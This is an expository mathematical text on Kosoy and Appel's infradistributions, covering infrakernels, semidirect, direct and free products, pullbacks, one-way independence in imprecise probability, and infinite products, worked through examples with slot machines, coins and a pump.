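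### Infrakernels as continuous maps

For a Markov kernel, only the second condition needs checking, which is continuity, or what probabilists call Feller continuity. The Lipschitz condition holds because an ordinary expectation has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Kosoy and Appel found that the condition on shared almost-supports also holds automatically, although this is not obvious.

Infrakernels have nearly the same description. Kosoy and Appel define a distance between two infradistributions h and h′ on the same space as the supremum of

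|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, ‖f‖, Li(f))

over the bounded Lipschitz payoffs f, where ‖f‖ is the supremum of |f| and Li(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. The size of the distance depends on the metric chosen for the space, but which sequences converge does not, as long as the metric is complete.

The three conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee continuity in this distance. Keep the same X, and let Murphy turn a certain win into a loss for a fee of n:

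K(1/n)(f) = min(f_win, f_lose + n), K(0)(f) = f_win.

This is an infrakernel, because the value of any fixed payoff is eventually f_win and compactness problems do not arise when Y is finite. But the payoff f_win = n, f_lose = −n is worth 0 under K(1/n) and n under K(0). If "win" and "lose" are at distance 1, then Li(f) = 2n, so K(1/n) is at least ½ away from K(0) for every n.

The extra condition limits how much large rewards can matter. For each compact set C of inputs and each ε > 0, there must be a cap B such that, for every x in C, the belief moves by at most ε if we delete every a-measure with a reward above B from K(x) and then restore the missing higher rewards. Kosoy and Appel call this b-uniformity. They proved that the infrakernels with this property are exactly the bounded continuous functions from X to □Y. Every crisp infrakernel has it, since the rewards that matter are all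 0. Appel thought the condition might as well be part of the definition, because it excludes so little.

### Why the joint belief is an infradistribution

The formula for h⋉K makes sense only if λx.K(x)(λy.f(x, y)) is in the domain of h, so it has to be bounded and continuous. The shared Lipschitz constant bounds it by L_K·‖f‖. Continuity is harder to show because both the belief K(x) and the payoff λy.f(x, y) change with x. Suppose xₙ converges to x. The sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the third condition gives a compact set in Y that is an ε-almost-support for K(x) and every K(xₙ). On the product of the two compact sets, f is uniformly continuous, so for large n, replacing f(xₙ, y) by f(x, y) changes the value under K(xₙ) only slightly. By the second condition, K(xₙ)(λy.f(x, y)) converges to K(x)(λy.f(x, y)).

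The semidirect product is monotone and normalised because h and each K(x) are. For concavity, each K(x) assigns a blend of two payoffs at least the same blend of their values. Because h is monotone and concave, the semidirect product satisfies the same inequality. Its Lipschitz constant is at most L_K L_h, since K magnifies a change in the payoff by at most L_K and h magnifies the result by at most L_h.

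The compact almost-support is C×D, where C is an ε-almost-support for h and D is a compact set that is an ε-almost-support for every K(x) with x in C. Suppose f and f′ agree on C×D. For x in C, the inner values differ by at most ε·d(f, f′), which changes the value of h by at most L_h·ε·d(f, f′). Outside C, they differ by at most L_K·d(f, f′), which changes the value of h by at most ε·L_K·d(f, f′). The total change is at most ε·(L_h + L_K)·d(f, f′), which we can make as small a fraction of d(f, f′) as we like by shrinking ε.

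If h and every K(x) are crisp, so is the semidirect product. The same holds for C-additivity, homogeneity, cohomogeneity, sharpness and having a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the sharp case, Murphy can pick any x in a set C and then any y in a set C_x, so he can pick any point in the set of all such pairs (x, y). Most of the proof shows that this set is compact.

### Forgetting the machine

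A player who cares only about winning can project the joint belief to the second stage. The result is the infrakernel pushforward:

(K∗(h))(f) = h(λx.K(x)(f)).

As found earlier, its value is 0.28 for the ticket on winning and 0.22 for the ticket on losing, so the probability of winning lies in [0.28, 0.78]. Murphy reaches the lower end with a 0.6 chance of a and the lowest chance of winning on each machine. He reaches the upper end with a 0.3 chance of a and the highest chance of winning on each machine, which gives 0.3·0.5 + 0.7·0.9 = 0.78.

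Mixtures and infima are special cases of K∗(h). If the attendant tosses a fair coin, h is an ordinary distribution, and K∗(h) is the equal mixture of K(a) and K(b), with a chance of winning in [0.3, 0.7]. If Murphy picks the machine, K∗(h) is the infimum of the two beliefs, and the chance of winning is in [0.2, 0.9]. The attendant's actual range for the chance of a gives an interval strictly between these two.

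When each K(x) is an ordinary distribution k(x), the pushforward along K is a Markov kernel pushforward. Suppose the manufacturer reveals that machine a wins with probability exactly 0.3 and machine b with probability exactly 0.6. Murphy can then vary only the choice of machine, so the chance of winning lies in [0.42, 0.51]. In set form, each a-measure (m, b) in H becomes (k∗m, b), where k∗m is the measure m pushed through the kernel in the ordinary way. If each k(x) puts all its probability on g(x), this is the pushforward along g. Randomness at the second stage can destroy sharpness, as it can in a mixture.

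### Murphy's options as a set

For the two machines, Murphy's whole plan consists of three numbers: the chance p of machine a, the chance q of winning on a and the chance r of winning on b. They determine a joint distribution:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine a | pq | p(1 − q) |
| Machine b | (1 − p)r | (1 − p)(1 − r) |

The ticket worth 0.13 corresponds to p = 0.3, q = 0.2 and r = 0.9. The chance of a win on a is then 0.06 and the chance of a loss on b is 0.07. Murphy loses nothing by writing down the whole plan before the attendant chooses. Any p gives the two machines nonnegative weights, so the q that is worst for machine a alone is still the worst choice, and so is the r that is worst for machine b alone.

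In general, Murphy picks an a-measure (m, b) from H and a function s that selects an a-measure s(x) = (m_x, b_x) from each set K(x). The function s has to be measurable, so that we can average over x, and the total weights and rewards it selects must stay below some bound. The measure m and the measures m_x combine like a distribution and a Markov kernel. The rewards combine as

b + ∫ b_x dm(x),

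so the joint option has the value

∫ (m_x(λy.f(x, y)) + b_x) dm(x) + b.

The set form of h⋉K consists of all these joint options, together with the usual mixtures, limits and copies with a higher reward. To keep track of the rewards, Kosoy and Appel add one extra point to Y and store b_x as weight on that point. This makes s an ordinary measure-valued kernel. After the combination, they turn the weight on the extra points back into a reward.

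For example, suppose Murphy can lower b's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2 for a fee of 0.1. A ticket on winning is then worth 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on machine b. Murphy's best plan still gives machine a a probability of 0.6, so the player reaches b with probability 0.4 and the fee adds 0.4·0.1 = 0.04 to the joint reward. Overall, the ticket is worth 0.6·0.2 + 0.4·0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, compared with 0.28 without the new option.

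For every choice of (m, b) and s, the value is at least (h⋉K)(f). At each x, the selected option has value at least K(x)(λy.f(x, y)), so averaging these values with m and adding b gives at least the value h assigns to the function λx.K(x)(λy.f(x, y)). To reach that bound, Murphy selects an option at each x that attains the minimum in K(x). Such an option exists because the only options that need to be considered have bounded weight and reward and form a compact set.

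If X is infinite, these separate choices must also form a measurable function. The usual tool is the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski selection theorem, which *Remarks on the existence of measurable selectors* (2021) generalises. The theorem applies when each x has a nonempty closed set of options in a Polish space and, for every open set U, the points x with an option in U form a measurable set.

The infrakernel conditions ensure this. Suppose xₙ converges to x and each xₙ has a best option in some closed set F. The bounded weights and rewards, together with the shared almost-supports, keep these options in a compact set, so a subsequence converges to a limit in F. By continuity, the limit is a best option at x. The points with a best option in F therefore form a closed set. Every open set of options is a countable union of closed ones, so the theorem's condition holds.

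The pushforward has a shorter description in set form. For each (m, b) in H, we mix the sets K(x) with the weights given by m and add b to every reward. The set form of K∗(h) is the union of the results, closed up in the usual way. Here, too, Murphy chooses m, whereas in an ordinary mixture m is fixed.

### More than two stages

Suppose a win entitles the player to a prize from a dispenser that sometimes jams. The dispenser works with probability between 0.5 and 1 after a win on machine a, and with probability exactly 0.8 after a win on machine b. A loss never brings a prize. The new infrakernel takes the machine and the result as a pair and returns a belief about the prize.

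Murphy again works backward. A ticket on the prize is worth 0.5 after a win on a, 0.8 after a win on b and 0 after any loss. Before the result is known, it is worth 0.2·0.5 = 0.1 on machine a and 0.4·0.8 = 0.32 on machine b. With the chance of a at 0.6, the ticket is worth 0.6·0.1 + 0.4·0.32 = 0.188.

The values 0.1 and 0.32 already combine the last two stages. We could have built, for each machine, a single joint belief about the result and the prize, and then attached it to h in one step. Kosoy and Appel prove that this works for any finite chain. Let h be a belief over X₀, and let each Kₙ be an infrakernel from X₀×…×Xₙ to Xₙ₊₁, so that every stage may depend on the entire history. The folded kernels Fₙ are

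F₀ = K₀,

Fₙ₊₁(x₀) = Fₙ(x₀) ⋉ (λ(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁).Kₙ₊₁(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₊₁)).

Then

(…((h⋉K₀)⋉K₁)…)⋉Kₙ = h⋉Fₙ.

For two kernels, unpacking either side gives the same expression:

h(λx₀.K₀(x₀)(λx₁.K₁(x₀, x₁)(λx₂.f(x₀, x₁, x₂)))).

The general case follows by induction. We also have to prove that each Fₙ is an infrakernel, by repeating the arguments about continuity and compact sets with x₀ as an additional variable. If we project away the intermediate stages, the same construction composes an infrakernel from X to Y with one from Y to Z. With this composition, Polish spaces form a category whose arrows are infrakernels.

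Lipschitz bounds multiply, so ten stages with a bound of 2 each give a folded kernel with a bound of 1,024. This growth is a problem only in an infinite chain.

### Recovering the first stage

Adding a second stage ought not to change what the player believes about the first. If we build h⋉K and project it back to X, we would like to recover h. This holds whenever every K(x) is C-additive. Let f be a payoff on X, and write pr_X for the map that sends (x, y) to x. Then

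(pr_X∗(h⋉K))(f) = h(λx.K(x)(λy.f(x))) = h(λx.f(x)) = h(f).

Inside K(x), f(x) is a constant payoff because it doesn't depend on y, so its value is f(x) by C-additivity. The belief h can be any infradistribution. The gaming-hall belief passes this test because K(a) and K(b) are crisp. It still passes with the fee of 0.1 on machine b, since K(b) remains C-additive.

Without C-additivity the projection can fail even if the second stage has only one possible outcome. A payoff on a one-point space is just a number c, and probability theory allows only one belief about it, under which c is worth c. An infradistribution has more freedom. One example is

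k(c) = min(2c, (1 + c)/2).

Murphy's two options are a weight of 2 with no reward, and a weight of ½ with a reward of ½. The function k is monotone, concave and Lipschitz, with k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1, so it meets all the requirements. But k(½) = min(1, ¾) = ¾.

Let every machine lead to this second stage, so that K(a) = K(b) = k. After the projection, a ticket that pays ½ whichever machine the attendant chose is worth ¾. A ticket that pays ½ on a and nothing on b was worth 0.3·½ = 0.15 and is now worth 0.3·¾ = 0.225. Tickets that pay only 0 or 1 keep their values, because k maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so checking only the probabilities of events would not detect the problem.

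For payoffs between 0 and 1, a projection can raise values but never lower them, because k is concave with k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1, so k(c) ≥ c in that range. Outside that range, values can also fall, as with k(2) = 1.5 and k(−1) = −2 in this example. C-additivity is necessary for the projection to preserve every first-stage belief. When h is certain of x, the projected value of a constant c is K(x)(c), which must equal c for the belief to be preserved.

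### Joint beliefs that do not split

The disintegration theorem of ordinary probability splits any joint distribution into a first stage and a kernel. Kosoy and Appel have no such theorem for arbitrary joint infradistributions, and two machines with a common fault show the difficulty. Suppose the attendant tosses a fair coin, and a hidden switch makes both machines always win or both always lose. Nobody knows how the switch is set. Murphy sets it once for both machines, so the joint belief is

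j(f) = min(½f(a, win) + ½f(b, win), ½f(a, lose) + ½f(b, lose)).

The ticket for winning on a or losing on b is worth ½ under j, because it pays on exactly one of the machines whichever position the switch is in. A ticket that pays only for a win on a is worth 0, and so is a ticket that pays only for a loss on b.

If j were a semidirect product with a C-additive kernel K, its first stage would have to be the fair coin, by the projection property. The value of any payoff would then be the average of its value on a under K(a) and its value on b under K(b). A win on a would be worth 0 under K(a), and a loss on b would be worth 0 under K(b), so the combined ticket would be worth 0. Its value under j is ½ because j does not let Murphy choose separately for each machine, as the semidirect product does.

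We can still build the belief j easily by giving the switch its own stage. Murphy sets the switch, the coin selects the machine, and the switch determines the result. Projecting this three-stage belief onto the machine and the result gives j.

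## Two unrelated coins: why the order of a product matters

A hidden switch connected the two machines. Suppose instead that two coins, x and y, are unrelated. Coin y is fair. The player knows nothing about coin x, so Murphy can give it any chance of heads from 0 to 1. A ticket pays 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't.

Write u for the belief about x and c for the belief about y:

u(f) = min(f_heads, f_tails),

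c(f) = ½f_heads + ½f_tails.

Kosoy and Appel combine beliefs about unrelated things with the direct product. For h₁ over X and h₂ over Y,

(h₁×h₂)(f) = h₁(λx.h₂(λy.f(x, y))).

The direct product is the semidirect product with K(x) = h₂ for every x. A constant K meets all three infrakernel conditions, so any two infradistributions have a direct product.

Take x first. Whichever side x shows, a fair coin matches it with probability ½, so Murphy's choice of x makes no difference:

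(u×c)(match) = min(½, ½) = ½.

Now take y first. Whichever side y shows, Murphy can make x show the other:

(c×u)(match) = ½·0 + ½·0 = 0.

The gap arises because Murphy has more options when y comes first. With x first, he picks one chance that x lands heads. With y first, he picks two: q_H for when y landed heads and q_T for when y landed tails. The chance of a match is then ½q_H + ½(1 − q_T), which is 0 when q_H = 0 and q_T = 1. With x first, q_H and q_T must be equal, so the chance of a match is always ½.

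### What "independent" still means

In both products, Murphy has the same options at the second stage whatever happened at the first, but his choice among them can depend on what happened. This distinction doesn't arise in probability theory, because a precise belief gives Murphy only one option.

If someone puts coin x under a cup before y lands, they can't arrange a mismatch, and the ticket is worth ½. If they might have seen y first, the player can guarantee nothing, and the ticket is worth 0. Both products describe coins that are "unrelated" in the sense that y doesn't limit which side x can show, but they make different assumptions about whether x can depend on y.

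Order matters, but grouping does not. For three beliefs, (h₁×h₂)×h₃ and h₁×(h₂×h₃) both unpack to

h₁(λx.h₂(λy.h₃(λz.f(x, y, z)))).

Category theorists would say that the underlying monad is not commutative, and there are proposals for restoring the symmetry.

Projecting the product back to its two parts works if both beliefs are C-additive. Recovering h₁ requires h₂ to be C-additive, as it did for semidirect products. Recovering h₂ requires h₁ to be C-additive, because a payoff f on Y has the value h₂(f) at every x, and h₁ must return that constant unchanged. If the Double weight belief about the train comes first and a fair coin second, the projection to the train is correct, but a coin payoff that should be worth −1 is worth −2 because Murphy can double the weight.

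### Two identical boxes

The asymmetry can arise even when the two beliefs are identical. Peng's *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* (2010) gives an example, using the same product formula. Peng treats payoffs as losses, so his worst case is a supremum, where Kosoy and Appel's is an infimum. He calls Y independent from X if the uncertainty about Y's distribution stays the same after X takes a value, and he warns that this does not imply that X is independent from Y.

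The numbers in this example come from a ball game in the same book. A box holds 100 balls, of which between 20 and 25 are white, the same number are black, and the rest are yellow. White counts as 1, yellow as 0 and black as −1. Let x and y be the values of balls drawn from two such boxes, and let the payoff be x·y².

With x first, Murphy sees the colour of x before he influences y. After white he makes the average of y² as small as he can, which is 0.4, and after black he makes it as large as he can, which is 0.5. White and black are equally likely, with a chance of at most 0.25 each, so the lowest expected payoff is 0.25·0.4 − 0.25·0.5 = −0.025. With y first, it is 0, because x averages 0 whatever the number of white balls.

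For the payoff x²·y, the two values change places, so neither order is more cautious for every payoff. If one belief is precise, as with the two coins, putting it first never gives the higher value, because an average of minimums is at most the minimum of the averages.

### When the order makes no difference

Two precise beliefs commute, as in ordinary probability, and so do two free choices. If Murphy can pick any x from a compact set C and any y from a compact set D, the value is the minimum of f over C×D, whichever coordinate he picks first.

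For crisp beliefs about real numbers, these are nearly the only cases. Hu (2011), in *The Independence under Sublinear Expectations*, proved that if X and Y are each independent from the other, then either both beliefs are precise, or one variable is constant, or both beliefs are free choices. In worst-case terms, the proof runs as follows.

Suppose the two orders agree and the belief h₁ about x is not precise. Then there is a payoff φ(x) ≥ 0 whose best expectation is 1 and whose worst expectation is some ε below 1. For a number a, the worst expectation of a·φ(x) is

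G(a) = εa if a ≥ 0, and G(a) = a if a < 0.

Now let ψ be any payoff on y, and evaluate the product φ(x)·ψ(y). Taking x first gives G(h₂(ψ)), and taking y first gives h₂(G(ψ)), so these must be equal. Applying G repeatedly shrinks positive numbers towards 0 and leaves negative ones alone. In the limit,

h₂(min(ψ, 0)) = min(h₂(ψ), 0).

If we replace ψ with ψ − h₂(ψ), the right-hand side becomes 0, so none of Murphy's distributions can give any probability to outcomes where ψ is less than h₂(ψ). The worst expectation of ψ is therefore also its lowest possible value, which is what a free choice means. A fair coin doesn't meet this condition, because a ticket on heads is worth ½ but pays 0 on tails. A fair coin therefore cannot commute with a coin of unknown bias.

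The order of free choices also doesn't matter when there are more than two. *Maximally distributed random fields under sublinear expectation* (2022) shows that if Murphy can combine the values of several variables without restriction, the variables are independent in any order.

### Pulling a belief back

Sometimes a player has a belief about each coin but no idea how the coins are connected. Neither direct product fits, since each rules out some connections. Kosoy and Appel use two further operations, the pullback and the supremum, to build the belief that rules out none of them.

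The pullback along a map g takes a belief h about g(x) to the least informative belief about x that pushes forward to h:

pull_g(h)(f) = sup h(f′), over the payoffs f′ on Y with f′∘g ≤ f.

Each f′ is a bet on g(x) alone that never pays more than f, so its value under h is a guaranteed minimum for f. The pullback takes the largest of these minimums.

In Ellsberg's urn, red and black win and yellow loses, and the chance of winning lies in [1/3, 1]. A bet on the result has to pay the same for red and black, so it can pay at most min(f_red, f_black) for a win. The pullback is

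(1/3)·min(f_red, f_black) + (2/3)·min(f_red, f_black, f_yellow).

A ticket on winning is still worth 1/3, but a ticket on red is now worth 0, down from 1/3 under the original belief about colours. In general, pulling a belief back and then pushing it forward returns the same belief, while pushing it forward and then pulling it back can lose information but never add any.

In set form, the pullback is the preimage of H, the set of all a-measures (m, b) over X for which (g∗m, b) belongs to H. For the urn, those are the distributions that give red and black a combined chance of at least 1/3, together with copies with a higher reward. The pullback leaves total weights and rewards unchanged, so it preserves crispness, C-additivity and the other properties that depend on them. A free choice from C becomes a free choice from all the points that g sends into C.

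The pullback has two conditions besides the continuity of g:

- The belief h must depend only on payoffs at points that g can reach. Suppose h gives a draw probability 0.1, but no colour leads to a draw. A bet that pays M on a draw and 0 otherwise then pays 0 for every colour, yet it is worth 0.1·M. Since M can be as large as we like, the supremum for the payoff 0 is infinite.
- The map g must be proper, meaning that the points it sends into any compact set themselves form a compact set. If g sends every natural number to the same point, it is not proper. The pullback of certainty about that point would be complete ignorance about a natural number, which is not an infradistribution.

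### Keeping only what two beliefs both allow

The supremum of two beliefs about the same thing is the least informative belief that is at least as informative as each of them. In set form, it is the intersection H₁∩H₂. If one source puts the chance of a late train in [0.1, 0.5] and another puts it in [0.3, 0.8], a traveller who trusts both concludes that it is in [0.3, 0.5].

Two beliefs can also contradict each other. Certainty that a train will be late and certainty that it will be on time have no option in common, so they have no supremum. Even when two beliefs share options, their intersection can fail normalisation.

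The functional form is

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup p·h₁(f₁) + (1 − p)·h₂(f₂),

over all p between 0 and 1 and all payoffs with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f. The player splits f into two bets and values each under a different belief. The result can be higher than both h₁(f) and h₂(f).

### The free product

The free product pulls each belief back to the pairs (x, y) and takes the supremum:

h₁∗h₂ = sup(pull_X(h₁), pull_Y(h₂)),

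where pull_X and pull_Y are the pullbacks along the projections to X and Y. Murphy may pick any joint a-measure whose projections belong to H₁ and H₂.

For two fair coins, Murphy can give "both heads" and "both tails" a chance of t each and the two mismatches ½ − t each, for any t between 0 and ½. Each coin is still fair, and the chance of a match is 2t. Murphy can set t to 0, so a ticket that pays 1 on a match is worth 0. Under the direct product of the same two coins, the ticket is worth ½ because Murphy has no choice to make.

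Ignorance about the correlation doesn't always lower the value this much. Let both coins land heads with probability 0.8, and let a ticket pay 1 if both do. The direct product gives 0.64. Each pullback alone gives 0, because Murphy chooses how the other coin lands. The free product gives 0.6. To see why, consider two bets, one on each coin, that pay 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Their average payoff is 1 if both coins land heads, 0 if one does and −1 if neither does, so it never exceeds the ticket's payoff. Each bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and so is their average, so the ticket is worth at least 0.6. Murphy can keep it from being worth more by never letting both coins land tails.

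For the fair coin and the unknown coin, the free product is the same belief as the direct product with y first. Both allow any joint distribution in which y is fair. For Peng's boxes, the free product gives x·y² a value of −0.25, lower than either direct product does, because Murphy can let y be 0 whenever x is white and nonzero whenever x is black. When both beliefs are C-additive, every option in either direct product has the right projections and so belongs to the free product. The free product therefore never gives a payoff a higher value than either direct product does. For two free choices, all three products are the same.

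The free product is commutative and associative because intersection is. It consists of the joint a-measures that fit both beliefs, so neither coin has to come first.

### Existence and projection

If Y is not compact, the projection to X is not proper, and the pullback of h₁ alone need not be an infradistribution. The free product doesn't have this problem. For any ε > 0, there are compact sets C in X and D in Y such that the measures in H₁ put at most ε/2 outside C and those in H₂ put at most ε/2 outside D. A joint measure whose projections lie in H₁ and H₂ then puts at most ε outside C×D, which is compact.

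Normalisation is the remaining obstacle. Kosoy and Appel show that the free product exists exactly when H₁ and H₂ meet two conditions. Each must contain an option with reward 0, and these two options must have the same total weight. Each must also contain an option whose weight and reward add up to 1, and these two options must agree in both weight and reward. Both conditions hold if each belief is homogeneous or has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because each set then contains an option with weight 1 and reward 0.

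The belief k(c) = min(2c, (1 + c)/2) about a one-point space has no free product with a fair coin. Every option for the coin has weight 1, and every option for k with weight 1 has a reward of at least 1/3. In a free product, a payoff of 0 would therefore be worth 1/3 instead of the required 0.

If both beliefs are C-additive, the free product projects back to each of them. Suppose (μ, b) is an option in H₁. H₂ contains some distribution μ′ with reward 0, so it also contains (μ′, b). The joint option (μ×μ′, b) therefore belongs to the free product, and it projects to (μ, b). Without C-additivity, the projection may be more informative than the belief it came from. For example, the free product of the Double weight belief and a fair coin contains only options of total weight 1. Murphy can no longer double the weight, so the value of a payoff of 0.1 for a punctual train and 1 for a late one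 rises from 0.2 to 0.55.

### One-way independence in imprecise probability

Researchers on imprecise probability met the same difficulty before Kosoy and Appel. In *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities* (1999), Couso, Moral and Walley argued that several definitions of independence are useful, each in a different kind of situation. Their follow-up, *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000), compared six definitions.

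One standard definition of independence starts from epistemic irrelevance, a one-way relation that Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) defines Y as epistemically irrelevant to X if learning Y leaves the convex hull of the distributions for X unchanged. X and Y are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.

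When y comes first, y is irrelevant to x but not the other way round. After the player learns y, x may still have any chance of heads. But once the player sees that x landed heads, the chance that y did too can be anything from 0 to 1, because Murphy may have made x copy y or oppose it.

*Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) describes the same effect in a Markov chain with imprecise probabilities. Given the present state, the past is irrelevant to the future, but the future need not be irrelevant to the past. In an ordinary Markov chain, irrelevance in one direction implies irrelevance in the other.

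Peng's independence is stricter than irrelevance because it fixes the value of every joint payoff. With x first, each coin is irrelevant to the other, but x is not independent from y in Peng's sense. Independence would require the ticket on a match to be worth 0. Peng observed that his one-way relation often arises when Y happens after X. *Nonlinear Information Theory* (2026) applies his definition to communication channels and goes further, saying that asymmetric independence is the more common kind in practice. This is plausible for processes that unfold in time, but two boxes in separate rooms have no natural order, and each direct product lets one draw depend on the outcome of the other.

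Under strong independence, Murphy has to choose a distribution for each box before either draw, and so can't react to the first one. The draws are then independent in the ordinary sense. The payoffs x·y² and x²·y are both worth 0 under this belief. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) notes that strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance but not the reverse. Infradistributions can express strong independence in the same way as the hidden switch, by giving Murphy's choice its own stage before the draws.

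## A process that never ends: infinite products and stationary beliefs

A pump in a remote field is either stopped (state 0) or running (state 1), and its owner records the state once a day. If the pump is stopped today, the chance that it will be running tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.3. If it is running today, that chance is between 0.6 and 0.8. The same infrakernel applies every day:

K(0)(f) = min(0.9f₀ + 0.1f₁, 0.7f₀ + 0.3f₁),

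K(1)(f) = min(0.4f₀ + 0.6f₁, 0.2f₀ + 0.8f₁).

Suppose the pump is stopped today, and a ticket pays 1 if it is stopped tomorrow and running the day after. If the pump is still stopped tomorrow, Murphy sets the chance of a restart the day after to its minimum, 0.1. If it is running tomorrow, the ticket is worthless, so Murphy sets the chance of that to its maximum, 0.3. The ticket is therefore worth 0.7·0.1 = 0.07. The highest possible chance that the ticket pays is 0.9·0.3 = 0.27.

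Repeated semidirect products can value any ticket that pays out by a fixed date. The owner's income has no last day, though. Let xₙ be the state on day n, and suppose that each day's income counts half as much as the day before's:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + ⅛x₃ + …

To value this payoff, we need a belief about infinite histories.

### Cutting off the tail

Kosoy and Appel construct this belief as a limit of finite chains. Let Fₙ be the folded kernel for the first n + 1 stages, so that Fₙ(x₀) is the belief about x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ when the starting state is x₀. The infinite product works as follows:

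1. Choose a nonempty compact set Cᵢ of outcomes for each stage i.
2. Cut the payoff off after n + 1 stages by assuming the worst tail within those sets: fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) = inf f(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁, xₙ₊₂, …), over all tails with each xᵢ in Cᵢ.
3. Evaluate Fₙ(x₀)(fₙ), which involves only finitely many stages.
4. Let n grow. The limit is F∞(x₀)(f).

A first-stage belief h then gives the joint belief h⋉F∞.

For the pump, the whole set {0, 1} is compact, so we can take Cᵢ = {0, 1} at every stage. In the worst tail, the pump then never runs again. We could also take Cᵢ = {1}, which leaves Murphy no choice and assumes the pump never stops again. The table shows the value of the owner's income under both assumptions, starting from a stopped pump.

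| Days before the cut-off | Tail always stopped | Tail always running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.134 |

Both columns converge to 2/15, or about 0.133. We can check the limit directly because K is crisp, so constants and positive factors can move outside it. If V(x) is the value of future income from state x, then

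V(x) = K(x)(λy.½y + ½V(y)).

Murphy always picks the lower chance of running, which gives two linear equations with the solution V(0) = 2/15 and V(1) = 7/15.

### Why the choice of compact sets does not matter

Outcomes after day n can change the owner's discounted income by at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is the gap between the two columns. A similar bound holds for any continuous payoff on a product of compact sets. Such a payoff is uniformly continuous, so for every ε > 0 there is a stage after which the remaining outcomes can change it by at most ε.

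If a payoff is not continuous, its cut-off payoffs can depend entirely on the tail we assume. For example, let the payoff be the long-run share of days on which the pump runs. This payoff is not continuous, because two histories can agree for a million days and still have long-run shares of 0 and 1. Every cut-off payoff is 0 if we assume the pump is always stopped in the tail, and 1 if we assume it is always running.

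If the outcome spaces are not compact, we must also check that the chain mostly stays inside compact sets. Kosoy and Appel choose these sets one stage at a time. The set for stage i is an (ε/2ⁱ)-almost-support for the kernel at that stage, whenever the earlier outcomes lie in the sets chosen for them. The allowances ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on add up to ε, so the product of these sets works for the whole chain.

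If the limit exists, it doesn't depend on the choice of the sets Cᵢ. For large n, the cut-off payoffs from two different choices differ by at most ε on the product of almost-supports and by at most 2‖f‖ elsewhere. With Lipschitz constants of 1, their values differ by at most ε + 2ε‖f‖, which we can make as small as we like.

To show that the limit exists, we take the almost-supports as the sets Cᵢ. Moving the cut-off later replaces some worst-case outcomes with actual ones, which can't lower the payoff on those sets. The values can therefore fall at most 4ε‖f‖ below any level they have already reached, so they can't keep oscillating. Since they are also bounded, they converge.

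Taking the worst tail over an entire non-compact space can fail at an earlier step. Suppose x₁ is a number between 0 and 1, x₂ is a natural number, and the payoff is max(0, 1 − x₁x₂). For any x₁ above 0, a large enough x₂ brings the payoff down to 0. For x₁ = 0, the payoff is always 1. The cut-off payoff therefore jumps at x₁ = 0, so an infradistribution can't evaluate it. If x₂ can be at most N, the cut-off payoff is max(0, 1 − Nx₁), which is continuous.

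### Why constants have to keep their value

The one-point belief k(c) = min(2c, (1 + c)/2) distorted constant payoffs when we attached it as a second stage. In an infinite chain, the distortion builds up. A constant payoff of ½ is worth ¾ after one stage, ⅞ after two, and 1 in the limit. Every other positive constant, however small, also tends to 1, while 0 stays at 0. The limit therefore jumps at 0 and has no Lipschitz constant. A constant payoff of −1 is worth −2 after one stage and −4 after two, and has no limit.

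For general bounded payoffs, Kosoy and Appel rule this out by requiring every kernel to be C-additive. Constants then pass through each stage unchanged, and the Lipschitz constants stay at 1. Under this assumption, F∞ is itself a C-additive infrakernel. If all the kernels are also homogeneous, cohomogeneous, crisp or sharp, so is F∞.

C-additivity makes the infinite product consistent with the finite ones. If we project h⋉F∞ onto the first stages, we recover the belief that we had already built for those stages:

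pr∗(h⋉F∞) = h⋉Fₙ,

where pr keeps x₀, …, xₙ₊₁. The ticket on "0, then 1" is still worth 0.07 when infinitely many days follow. For the pump, these projections determine the whole belief, because every continuous payoff is within ε of one that depends on finitely many days. If the kernels are ordinary Markov kernels, the infinite product is the usual probability distribution over infinite histories.

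Kosoy and Appel later proved a more general theorem from what they call niceness conditions:

1. For each bounded continuous payoff f, the value K(x)(f) is lower semicontinuous in x.
2. Every K(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.
3. For inputs in a compact set, the beliefs K(x) share compact almost-supports.
4. Every constant c satisfies K(x)(c) ≥ c.
5. If payoffs are restricted to [0, 1], K(x)(1) = 1.

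An infradistribution for payoffs in [0, 1] meets the fourth and fifth conditions automatically. If it also meets the Lipschitz condition, then K(x)(c) = c, since the value of a payoff of c can exceed the value of a payoff of 0 by at most c. For unrestricted payoffs, an infradistribution that meets the second and fourth conditions must be C-additive. So the later theorem doesn't make k any more acceptable.

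The theorem is more general in two other ways. It requires only lower semicontinuity in x, rather than continuity, and it covers inframeasures, which relax normalisation and may give the payoff 0 a positive value. For example, suppose each stage has a ½ chance of ending the process with the best possible payoff, 1. A payoff of c is then worth ½ + ½c after one stage, and 1 in the limit. Values rise as we add stages, so projecting back no longer returns the original belief, but the limit exists.

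Kosoy and Appel wanted to allow an inframeasure, ⊥, that gives every payoff its maximum value. Murphy avoids any state that leads to ⊥, so a kernel that maps a state to ⊥ marks that state as impossible.

### A new choice every day

In the chain above, Murphy can choose a different chance of a restart every day. The owner may instead have meant that the pump has a single fixed restart chance p, known only to be between 0.1 and 0.3. The chance of "0, then 1" from a stopped pump is then (1 − p)·p, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.21. With a new choice every day, the range is 0.07 to 0.27. To reach 0.07, Murphy has to use 0.3 on the first day and 0.1 on the second.

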